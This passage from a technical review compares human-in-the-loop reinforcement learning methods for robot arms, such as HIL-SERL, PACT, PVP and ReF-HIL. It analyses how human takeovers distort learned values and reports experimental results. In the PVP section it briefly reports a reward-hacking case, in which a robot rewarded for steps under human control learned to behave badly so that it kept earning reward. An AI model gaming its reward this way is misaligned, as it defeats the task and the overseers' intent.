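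This works well if people's correct actions are consistent and their mistakes vary. But if someone repeats a mistake, such as always lifting an object higher than necessary, σ is small at that point and SiLRI keeps the robot close to the unnecessary movement. The limit is not scheduled to fade, so more practice would not necessarily remove the habit.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. Each task began with 20 demonstrations, followed by 40 to 65 minutes of practice, and the same person supervised every method on a given task. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed it without help.

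SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, saving 18 minutes. In the cabinet task, it reached about 90% after 15 minutes. The researchers then tested the trained robots on four tasks, with 15 trials per condition. In the disturbed trials, someone moved the object while the robot was working. Each cell gives the success rate first without a disturbance, then with one.

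| Method | Close a bin | Push a T-shaped block | Hang the knot | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% / 7% | 53% / 27% | 53% / 27% | 87% / 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% / 33% | 27% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 47% / 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% / 47% | 47% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 87% / 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% / 93% | 67% / 47% | 100% / 53% | 87% / 80% |

(ConRFT fine-tunes a large pretrained model and gives imitation a small, fixed weight.)

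HIL-SERL does far worse here than in the experiments by its developers, Luo and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 centimetres and let the arm rotate freely, so the robot had much more to explore. Their longest run was also shorter than most of Luo and colleagues' runs. HIL-SERL may therefore have scored 0% on the knot task because it needed more time, while imitation gave SiLRI a head start.

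One comparison separates how fast the robot learns from the level it finally reaches. When Zhao and colleagues removed the imitation term from SiLRI, the robot reached a similar level on the bin task about 13 minutes later. When they instead fixed the imitation weight at 0.5, the robot at first learned as fast as with SiLRI but got worse as more flawed corrections came in. Imitating these corrections at a constant weight lowered the level it reached within the session. HG-DAgger showed the same pattern on the knot task, where it beat the reinforcement-learning methods in the first ten minutes but its success rate later fell to 40%.

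The researchers also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push the block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Across two training runs, one with each operator, SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% in the last ten minutes. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. With only one run per operator, the difference between runs could be due to chance as well as skill.

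Timing mattered too, especially for HIL-SERL and ConRFT. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake made the robot rely on help and slowed learning, so they wrote rules for the operator:

- Complete the first three to five attempts for the robot.
- After that, if it goes badly off course, let it continue until time runs out.
- If it goes wrong twice in the same place, take over earlier on the next attempt, at the point where the error begins.
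- After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The researchers admit that nobody can follow these rules strictly. The rules go against most supervisors' instinct to rescue the robot as soon as it struggles. Letting it fail gives the critic examples of what happens without a rescue.

### When the takeover itself is clumsy

The robots described so far learned one task at a time with small networks. Many newer robots start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence improved such a model with practice and human corrections in *π\*0.6* (2025). Its method, RECAP, first trains a network to estimate the value of each situation. It then labels recorded actions by whether they led to a better outcome than expected, and trains the policy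 to predict actions from the situation and the label.

Suppose a robot grasped a cup by the rim in three recordings and by the handle in one, and only the handle worked well. Plain imitation would choose the rim 75% of the time. A policy trained on recordings labelled by quality will favour the handle when given the "good" label at run time. The failed grasps are still useful because the policy learns from them which grasps belong under the other label.

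Labeling what people do is difficult. According to *ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG, methods such as RECAP and HIL-SERL usually assume that corrections are good. That assumption is risky for a humanoid robot. When an XPENG robot is about to fail, it pauses while an operator in a virtual-reality headset copies its posture as closely as possible, down to the fingers. The operator then controls its body and hands with almost no sense of touch. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before making progress.

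ROVE splits each takeover into an *adaptation* stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a *recovery* stage, in which the task moves forward. It subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failure. If a person has to take over, ROVE subtracts the 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage.

The position of this penalty affects what the critic learns from a takeover with 40 steps of hesitation followed by 100 steps of successful recovery. If the penalty comes after the hesitation, the return is about −640 from the start of the takeover and about −100 from the start of the recovery, so the critic treats the hesitation as part of the failure. If the penalty comes at the start of the takeover, the return just after it is about −140, so the hesitation looks like part of a good recovery. RLIF also places its penalty just before the takeover, which makes sense only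 if the person takes control smoothly.

ROVE's critic is designed to be optimistic. Its error gets a weight of 0.7 when a recorded outcome is better than its estimate and 0.3 when the outcome is worse. If half of the recoveries from some position take 100 steps and half take 300, an ordinary critic would estimate −200, but this one estimates −160. The best 30% of action sequences by estimated advantage get the "good" label, whether a person or the robot produced them. The critic also learned from 180 videos per task of people doing the task by hand, and half of the videos show failures.

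The researchers tested two tasks, erasing marks from a whiteboard (20 trials) and putting bread into a toaster (30 trials). The robot started from about 220 demonstrations per task, then practiced for three rounds with takeovers, and each round added 69 to 104 attempts. Success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. HG-DAgger copied every correction from the same attempts, and the bad ones lowered its success rate below that of the policy trained on demonstrations alone in both tasks. Its robot often hesitated, as the operators had.

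The evidence for the exact position of the penalty is weaker. In a version of ROVE with a longer lookahead than usual, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials out of 20 per version.

### Replacing the supervisor with a program

All these methods need someone to watch the robot throughout training. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to hand most of that work to a learned advisor, which decides when to step in and then steers the robot.

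The advisor estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks at the last eight steps. It adds up how far the progress at each step fell short of 0.005, the pace of an attempt that finishes in 200 steps, with recent steps counting more:

risk = (1 − V(now)) × Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − progress i steps ago)

If the estimate has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, the sum is 0.028 and the risk is 0.7 × 0.028 = 0.02. If it has risen by 0.01 per step to reach 0.3, the risk is −0.02. The advisor intervenes when a network predicts a risk of 0 or higher. This resembles the progress rule in *Q-OIL*, but it responds to a pause in progress as well as to a setback.

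The advisor corrects the robot by searching a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation that turned out well. It then steers the robot towards the more advanced position reached in that attempt. A person can still take over if this fails.

Deng and colleagues added this advisor to HIL-SERL and trained one robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a tube and folding a towel. With the advisor, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under ordinary HIL-SERL, and their share fell on every task. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

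The reduction in human control is more convincing than the improvement in success rate. With 20 trials per task, that improvement amounts to seven extra successes in 100 trials, which could easily be luck. The reduction in human control leaves out some human work, however, because the advisor's memory and its estimate of progress both come from recordings made before training, including past interventions. Deng and colleagues note that the advisor may fail in situations its memory does not cover.

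Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to help during the training itself. A scheduler repeatedly chooses who controls the robot:

- the robot's own policy,
- a controller that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, or
- a programmed plan, which combines prepared movements with the estimated positions of the objects.

The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time. Actions by the two helpers go into both replay buffers, as human corrections do in HIL-SERL.

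A scheduler like this could easily keep choosing a reliable helper and never detect that the robot had improved. So at regular intervals, the system makes the robot act alone for a while. The robot passes if it finishes the task or moves far enough along the demonstrated path without straying from it. After several passes in a row, these unassisted periods get longer. The test favours the demonstrated route, so a robot with a different but equally good approach could fail unless it finished the task within the period.

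The researchers again used one arm and five tasks, with three sets of 20 trials per task. Training took 29 to 131 minutes. AutoSERL, one of the systems in the comparison, guides the robot back to a single demonstration.

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

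People hardly had to intervene, but a person or one of the helpers still controlled the robot for 56% of the steps on average. On a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%. The rise in unaided success shows that the policy had learned to do the task rather than relying on help.

Removing the programmed plan lowered success the most. Success fell to 0% on both tasks where the researchers tried this, the same as with no help at all. Without the controller that follows the demonstration, it was 50% and 47%. Someone had to write the plan, so part of the human contribution had moved from supervising to programming. All versions trained for the same limited time, so it is unclear whether longer training would have raised the zeros, as in HIL-SERL's dashboard task.

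The two papers also show how much intervention rates can vary between experiments. Both report HIL-SERL's results for wiping a whiteboard with the same type of arm. People controlled 30.5% of the steps in the earlier paper and 63.1% in the later one, while the success rate was 85% in both. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to judge how much human effort a new method saves when the intervention rate without it can double from one paper to another.

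### Learning on the job

*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, a system in which a person monitors a working robot and takes over when necessary, so that the job gets done even while the policy is unreliable. As the robot works, Sirius retrains the policy on the data collected so far and deploys the new version. The policy learns by weighted imitation, with weights that depend on where people intervened.

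Part of this weighting relies on trust, because if the person leaves the robot alone, Sirius counts that in favour of what it was doing. The study by Wang and colleagues with coloured shapes showed that a lack of intervention is weak evidence while a robot is still poor at its task, so this assumption is safer when the robot already works fairly well. *Robot Learning on the Job* also names the strain of constant monitoring as a problem for future work.

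When a person stays involved, it is important to measure the robot's performance separately from the team's. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), a follow-up with 12 simulated and 10 real tasks, measures both after each round of deployment. It reports the robot's success without human intervention and the whole system's success while a monitor checks for problems.

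Other researchers track how often people still have to help. In *ARMADA* (2025), which presents a system that detects its own failures and then signals for help, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA's share started higher because of the way the system rewinds after a failure, which left more room for a reduction.

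The intervention rate is also an indirect measure of what the robot has learned. If supervisors hold a better robot to a higher standard, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, the rate will understate the robot's progress. If they grow tired or get used to its mistakes, the rate will fall even if the policy stays the same.

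## What takeovers do to the learned values

The critic's values show what a robot learned from a person's help more directly than the intervention rate does. After a takeover, the log contains a success that the robot did not achieve alone, and the critic may credit it to the wrong actions. Researchers who have looked for these errors disagree about whether they make the values too high or too low, and about where to correct them.

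### A funnel around the slot

Luo and colleagues examined HIL-SERL's critic at several stages of training as a robot arm learned to insert a memory card. They plotted how often the gripper visited each position, how highly the critic valued the robot's action there, and how much that value depended on the exact action. To measure this dependence, they changed the action by random amounts of up to 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, and computed the variance of the critic's estimates over 100 changes. The variance would be 0.09 if half of the changes left the value at 0.8 and half lowered it to 0.2, but only 0.0001 if the lower value were 0.78.

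During training, the robot's visits formed a funnel that narrowed from the varied starting positions to the slot. The positions it visited most also had higher values and greater sensitivity, so the critic rated the robot's own movement highly there and small departures from it much lower. In Luo and colleagues' view, the robot builds the funnel by practising around the paths given by the demonstrations and corrections. With HG-DAgger, which only imitates, the visits were more spread out and the funnel was less distinct.

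It is unclear how much of this pattern came from the corrections. A narrow slot requires precise movements, so a robot that learned alone might develop a funnel too. Only maps from a robot trained without corrections could settle this. High sensitivity also doesn't make a critic accurate, since it can assign very different values to two movements and still rank them wrongly.

Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make training unstable.

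### What a rescued mistake is worth

Suppose that whenever the robot presses the card down at an angle and jams it, a person takes over, lifts the card until it is straight, and presses it in, which earns a reward of 1. The robot could instead straighten the card before pressing, but then its press works only half the time, and a failed press ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.9.

The value of jamming the card depends on how the critic learns.

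- **Recorded returns** are the discounted rewards that actually followed each action. The jam came two steps before the reward, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Straightening the card first is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
- **Episode-level labels** mark every step of a successful attempt as a success. Jamming the card gets a value of 1, and straightening it first gets 0.5.
- **One-step updates**, which HIL-SERL uses, look up the value of the action that the robot itself would take next. If it would keep pushing on the jammed card, which achieves nothing, jamming is worth 0. If it has learned to lift the card, lifting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and jamming is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.41.

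| How the critic learns | Jam the card | Straighten it first |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded returns | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Episode-level labels | 1 | 0.5 |
| One-step updates, robot cannot free the card | 0 | 0.45 |
| One-step updates, robot can free the card | 0.41 | 0.45 |

When trained on recorded returns or episode-level labels, the robot learns to jam the card because the person's rescue works better than its own attempts. More data won't help because, as with the rescued shortcut, the estimates are correct for the robot and the person acting together but wrong for a robot that will later work alone.

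One-step updates converge to the correct values if the critic is a table and the robot tries every action in every state. A neural network critic can still make errors during training. When the card is jammed, the critic is trained only on the person's lift, because the person takes over before the robot can push. If the critic generalises from the lift and values the push at 0.4, jamming the card gets a value of 0.36 instead of 0. A failed push on a jammed card would lower the estimate, but the robot never makes one while the person always steps in first.

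This probably explains the warning from Luo and colleagues. Early in training, long takeovers supply most of the successes and prevent many failures. The resulting error comes from generalisation and limited data, so letting the robot sometimes fail should reduce it.

In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026), the actor compares its own action with a stored one and imitates whichever has the higher value. *ReF-HIL* says that the critic learns these values from recorded returns and points out that a later rescue can raise the value of an earlier mistake. The actor might then imitate the mistake.

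Human data can also lower inflated values. *ROVE* compares two critics on a single recording of a robot erasing a whiteboard. The critic trained without videos of people overestimated the value of moments when the robot had erased only part of the writing. The critic trained with them gave these moments lower values, which followed the robot's progress more closely. *ROVE* attributes the difference to people's recordings including recoveries from unfinished or nearly failed states, which the robot's own attempts rarely cover.

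### Penalties in the reward

One remedy is to subtract points from the steps that lead up to a takeover. *Res-HIL* subtracts 0.05 points from the last action before a takeover, 0.03 from the one before it, and 0.018 from the one before that. It penalizes only the first two takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward of 10 for success. The ordinary updates then spread the penalties to earlier actions, as they do with RLIF's penalty.

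The method is simple, but it may miss the mistake because three actions cover less than half a second on this robot. In *Q-OIL*, the simulated supervisor that best matched people reacted to a decline over nine steps.

The penalty is also small, at 0.05 points. In the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, a successful attempt takes about 19 steps and the discount factor is 0.97, so finishing one step later lowers the value at the start by about 0.17 points. The penalty can change which of two actions with nearly equal values ranks higher, but it cannot cancel a large overestimate, and it should hardly change the end point.

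Even so, tests that removed parts of the method on this task showed that the penalty had a clear effect on speed. The robot learns a correction, normally starting at zero, to a fixed policy that imitates 20 demonstrations. An additional loss trains the actor to imitate the person's actions during takeovers.

| Version | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Correction starts at random values | 100% | 16 minutes |
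| No penalty before takeovers | 92% | 30 minutes (stopped) |
| No imitation of the person | 20% | 30 minutes (stopped) |

The person's movements thus mattered much more than the timing of the takeovers, at least on this task. Without the penalty, the person also had to intervene throughout.

On five tasks, Res-HIL succeeded in 88% to 100% of test attempts after 20 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL reached 84% to 100% on the three insertion tasks but never succeeded at routing a cable. This comparison is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because Res-HIL started with a policy that already routed the cable in 46% or 70% of attempts, depending on the number of cameras.

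HIL-SERL was faster on the insertion tasks. But when inserting a ventilation lid, it sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening instead of inserting one edge first. The researchers counted this as a failure because it could damage the parts. If they had counted it as a success, HIL-SERL would have scored 100%. A reward based only on the final position doesn't favor the person's safer route.

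### Preferring the person's action in the critic

Instead of changing the reward, a designer can tell the critic what certain actions should be worth. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, do this without any task reward. Their method, PVP, works as follows:

1. At every step of a takeover, the critic learns to give the person's action a value of 1 and the action that the robot proposed a value of −1.
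2. For all recorded steps, it also learns to satisfy Q(s, a) = γ max Q(s′, ·), which spreads these values to steps without a takeover.
3. Half of each training batch comes from takeovers, so that rare corrections keep their influence.

Peng and colleagues first considered an ordinary reward of 1 for each step under human control. The robot learned to behave badly all the time, because that kept the person in control and earned it more reward. Q-OIL uses two critics to avoid this incentive. PVP instead labels the value of each action directly, so the labels don't add up over a takeover.

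PVP can still value an early mistake too highly. In the memory-card example, the person's lift and final press both get a value of 1. Jamming the card gets 0.9 because it leads to a state where the best action is worth 1. Straightening the card first also gets 0.9, because it leads to the state where the person pressed. PVP discourages the jam only if the person takes over in time to override it.

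In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, PVP cars completed 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of them under human control. HG-DAgger reached 4.5% with 51,000 steps, and the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method reached 82% after a million. Without the rule that spreads the labelled values to other steps, PVP's success rate fell to 22%, so labelling only the takeover steps was not enough.

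In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP succeeded in 73% of tests. Success fell to 33% when the batches were not balanced, and also to 33% when the robot's own steps were left out. Peng and colleagues also tried a loss that pushes the two values apart without fixing them at 1 and −1. The values then grew so large that it was hard to tell the executed actions from the robot's proposals, and success fell to 27%.

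Adding the task reward also lowered success, from 73% to 47% in CARLA and from 86% to 76% in the first simulator. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. Another possible reason is that the two signals use different scales. If a person's action leads to success only after many steps, its discounted reward might be 0.3, while PVP trains the critic towards 1.

The method assumes the person always does the right thing, and Peng and colleagues report that poor human actions damage learning. Some comparisons also use very few training runs, and each score comes from the best version saved during training.

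### Lowering the value of the mistake

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method that keeps the task reward and searches for the mistake before the takeover. A network first learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch from that point until progress resumes or the person steps in.

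PACT then compares the critic's values for the robot's action and the person's action at the start of the takeover. If the robot's action has the higher value, PACT lowers the critic's targets in the marked stretch. It subtracts the full difference at the end of the stretch but only about 5% of it at the beginning, because early actions are less likely to have caused the takeover. For example, if the robot's action is worth 0.7 and the person's 0.5, the targets fall by 0.01 at the beginning and by 0.2 at the end.

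Liu and colleagues tested the effect on the critic by comparing its estimates with recorded returns in the marked stretches of successful attempts. Positive numbers mean the critic's estimate was higher than the recorded return.

| Task | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick up a toy banana | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Move a toy eggplant to a plate | +0.054 | −0.146 |
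| Move a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that PACT suppresses overestimation. But on four of the five tasks, PACT's values fell below the recorded returns by more than HIL-SERL's values exceeded them. PACT's lower values are an improvement if the recorded returns are higher than the robot would get acting alone, which is plausible because those returns include the effect of the person's rescue.

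HIL-SERL's positive numbers are not conclusive either, because the critic may have correctly predicted that the robot would finish faster than in the recordings. If the reward for success is 1, a recording that ended 50 steps later has a return of 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36. If the robot could now finish in 43 steps, the correct value would be 0.42, which is 0.06 higher.

With PACT, the robots' average success rate rose from 58% to 82.5%, the intervention rate fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and training took less time. PACT also includes a loss that pulls the actor towards the person's action and away from the robot's rejected one. On the block task, Liu and colleagues tested the correction to the critic separately from this loss.

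| Version after 30 minutes | Success | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACT | 90% | 32.5% |
| No correction to the critic | 60% | 41.3% |
| No extra loss for the actor | 80% | 45.0% |

The correction seems to help, though the measurements don't show clearly how accurate it is. It assumes the person's action is better than the robot's, which was often untrue in *Q-OIL*. When the critic correctly rates the robot's action higher, PACT treats this as an error and lowers the values of the steps before it. Liu and colleagues also warn that the progress estimate can be wrong in tasks with repeated movements.

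### Withholding credit for rescued attempts

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from episode-level labels, the kind that gave the jam a value of 1. Its method, HABC, fine-tunes a large pretrained model for a two-armed robot. One part of the critic estimates the chance of success from each state, and another estimates the number of steps still needed. The policy then imitates its own successful actions, with more weight on those that lead to states with better estimates.

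HABC uses the outcome of an attempt to label only the steps the robot takes after the last takeover. Earlier mistakes are therefore not credited with a success, and the person's corrections are not blamed for a failure. The steps under human control still serve as examples to imitate, and those from successful attempts also help train the estimate of how many steps remain.

This removes a false label but can leave a biased sample. In the experiments, people took over about half of the attempts that were going to fail and finished the task themselves. The robot took no further steps in these attempts, so they provided no labels for the success estimate.

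Suppose that out of 100 attempts the robot succeeds in 40, fails in 30, and needs a rescue in the other 30. Its true success rate without help is 40%. Labelling the rescued attempts as successes gives an estimate of 70%. Leaving them out, as HABC does, gives 40 out of 70, or 57%, which removes less than half of the error. The remaining error would disappear if the person always let the robot resume from a corrected position and if outcomes from those positions were representative of its ordinary work.

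Fang and colleagues trained robots to pack a pencil pouch, a paper bag and a snack bag. Robots that only imitated demonstrations succeeded 36%, 44% and 12% of the time, respectively. After a first phase of practice, HABC reached 60%, 78% and 22%, higher than the other methods achieved with the same amount of practice. After further rounds, its best versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%.

During one recorded attempt, the critic's estimated chance of success fell after a missed grasp and recovered while a person restored the grip, as it should. But no experiment changed the labelling rule alone. The closest comparison method labels whole attempts and also discards many steps that HABC keeps, so the labels may not explain the difference in results.

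*GAINS* (2026) deals with inconsistent rescues in another way. Its critic estimates the range of returns that may follow an action, and the robot chooses actions by the lower end of that range. If a person rescues a risky move eight times in ten, its average return may look good while the lower end stays near zero. This makes the robot cautious about moves that people rescue only some of the time, but it would not reveal a mistake that the person rescues every time. In simulation and on two physical systems, GAINS trained more efficiently and explored more safely than earlier methods.

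### Raising the value of human actions

*ReF-HIL* addresses the opposite error. One-step updates can undervalue a good correction, because its value depends on what the robot would do next. If the robot cannot yet press the card in, the person's lift is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, even though the person went on to succeed. Ranking the lift above the robot's push does not solve this, because the ranking is correct even if the lift is worth 0 and the push −0.1, and the robot still has no incentive to reach the straightened position.

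ReF-HIL therefore trains a separate critic and policy on successful human experience. Training penalizes the main critic when it gives this policy's action a lower value than the separate critic does, but not when it gives a higher one. If the separate critic's estimate is 0.6, the penalty pushes a main estimate of 0.2 upwards but does not change one of 0.8.

Two other rules limit which actions the critic can rate highly. The first is a ranking loss, which pushes the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover below the value of the human-derived action. The second is a "fence" around movements that resemble what people did in similar states. The actor follows the critic inside the fence, while outside it the value falls with distance from the human-derived action.

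The researchers compared the critic's value estimates with the recorded returns from a successful 57-step attempt at routing two cables, which the robot made late in training. After about five minutes of training, the full method's estimates differed from the returns by 0.136 on average. Without the guidance from human experience, the difference was 0.648, because the critic's estimates were reasonable near the end of the task but far too low earlier. The full method overestimated the values of some steps at first, but its estimates followed the returns closely after 45 to 55 minutes.

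The gain in success was large. Each figure below comes from 60 test attempts.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrew a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

Removing the value guidance lowered success on every task, most of all on cable routing, where it fell to 46.7%. Removing the fence lowered success on cable routing to 76.7% but raised it to 100% on gear fitting, so the fence can evidently exclude useful movements too.

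Another test supports limiting imitation. When the researchers added a constant pull towards the human-derived action inside the fence, the cable robot reached 45% success after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the pull. They trained each version once.

### Guiding the actor instead

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, argue for keeping takeovers out of the critic's targets. A takeover reflects the person's habits and attention as well as real danger. If a designer adds a penalty for predicted takeovers to the reward, the updates spread the influence of those habits and attention to the values of all earlier actions. The penalty also has to be weighed against the task reward on the same scale.

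In WHIRL, a network predicts the chance that the person will take over at the next step. The actor avoids actions that are likely to lead to a takeover, while the critic estimates only the task reward. Changing how strongly the actor avoids takeovers therefore doesn't corrupt the learned values.

Keeping the takeover signal in the actor protects the learned values, but the final policy may still change. With the published settings, the actor's penalty for a takeover that is certain to happen is at most 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 points, compared with a reward of 10 for success. If a risky action is worth 0.1 points more than a safe one, the penalty can make the actor choose the safe one even though the critic ranks the two correctly.

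Yin and colleagues tested WHIRL on a robot hand with 16 joints. All the methods below add a learned correction to the same fixed imitation policy.

| Task | Practice without takeovers | Practice with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
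| Open, fill and close a drawer | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

Takeovers alone made almost no difference to the final success rate. The improvement came with WHIRL's predictive network, but that network predicts rewards as well as takeovers and gives the critic extra training targets. To isolate the effect of predicting takeovers, the researchers set the weight on that prediction to zero on two tasks. Interventions then took longer to approach zero, so the prediction probably speeds up learning. The researchers trained each method only once per task, with one operator who knew which method was running.

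*OHP-RL* also guides the actor directly, on the grounds that sending preferences through the critic can weaken or distort them. After a takeover, the actor moves towards the person's action and away from the one that the person rejected. The strength of this pull depends on the critic:

weight = σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's current action))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.55 if the person's action is better by 0.2 and 0.45 if it is worse by 0.2. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the formula never gives less than about 0.27, so some pull remains even when the robot's action is much better. A separate loss lowers the weight in states from the robot's own practice.

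The experiments include a modified form of PVP, so they are the closest thing to a direct comparison between applying a signal to the critic and applying the same signal to the actor.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | Modified PVP | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 36% | 46% | 32% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 34% | 68% |

OHP-RL did better than the modified PVP on the two harder tasks. The modified PVP labels only the first step of each takeover and uses a target of 0.1 instead of 1, to avoid distorting values that also depend on a task reward, so these results don't show how the original PVP would have done.

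Success on the bell task was 100% with the varying weight, 76% with a fixed weight of 0.5, and 34% without the task reward's influence on the actor. In another test, people moved the robot to a safe area instead of back towards the goal, and success on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% for SiLRI. SiLRI imitates the person's movement more closely, so its success rate falls more when that movement only avoids danger.

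### Overvalued mistakes and undervalued corrections

*PACT* examined the robot's mistakes before a takeover, while *ReF-HIL* examined a whole successful attempt, so their opposite findings about the direction of the error can both be true. A critic can overvalue a mistake because it generalises from the rescue that follows, and undervalue a correction elsewhere because the robot cannot yet continue from there.

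Their reference values also differ. Liu and colleagues used returns that include the person's help. *ReF-HIL* used returns from a well-trained robot to judge critics from earlier stages of training. After five minutes, even a critic that correctly judged the robot's current policy would have given low values to the early steps. The low values in *ReF-HIL* underestimated what a better policy could achieve, which matters for learning speed, but they may have been accurate for the robot at that time.

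A cleaner test would return the robot to the state just before a takeover many times, let it continue alone, and average the results. This would measure the value of the mistake under the robot's own policy. On a physical robot, the test would require allowing the failures that takeovers are supposed to prevent.

The success rates also do not show which placement is best. Four of the papers include HIL-SERL, but on different tasks and with very different results.

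| Paper | Tasks | HIL-SERL's average success | New method's average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Res-HIL* | 5 | 56% | 97% |
| Liu and colleagues (PACT) | 5 | 58% | 83% |
| *ReF-HIL* | 5 | 5% | 96% |
| *OHP-RL* | 3 | 50% | 79% |

*ReF-HIL* and *OHP-RL* also both use SiLRI and HG-DAgger as baselines, but again on different tasks. The Fang and Yin teams built their own baselines around pretrained policies. None of these six experiments compares any two of the six new methods.

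Comparisons within a paper are more informative because the robot and the task stay the same. On PACT's block task, removing the correction to the critic lowered performance by 30 percentage points, and removing the extra loss for the actor lowered it by 10. On Res-HIL's peg task, removing the penalty in the reward lowered performance by 8 points, and removing the actor's imitation of the person lowered it by 80. The actor's loss mattered far more in Res-HIL, perhaps because it used the demonstrations and every step of each takeover, while PACT's used only the first step of each takeover.
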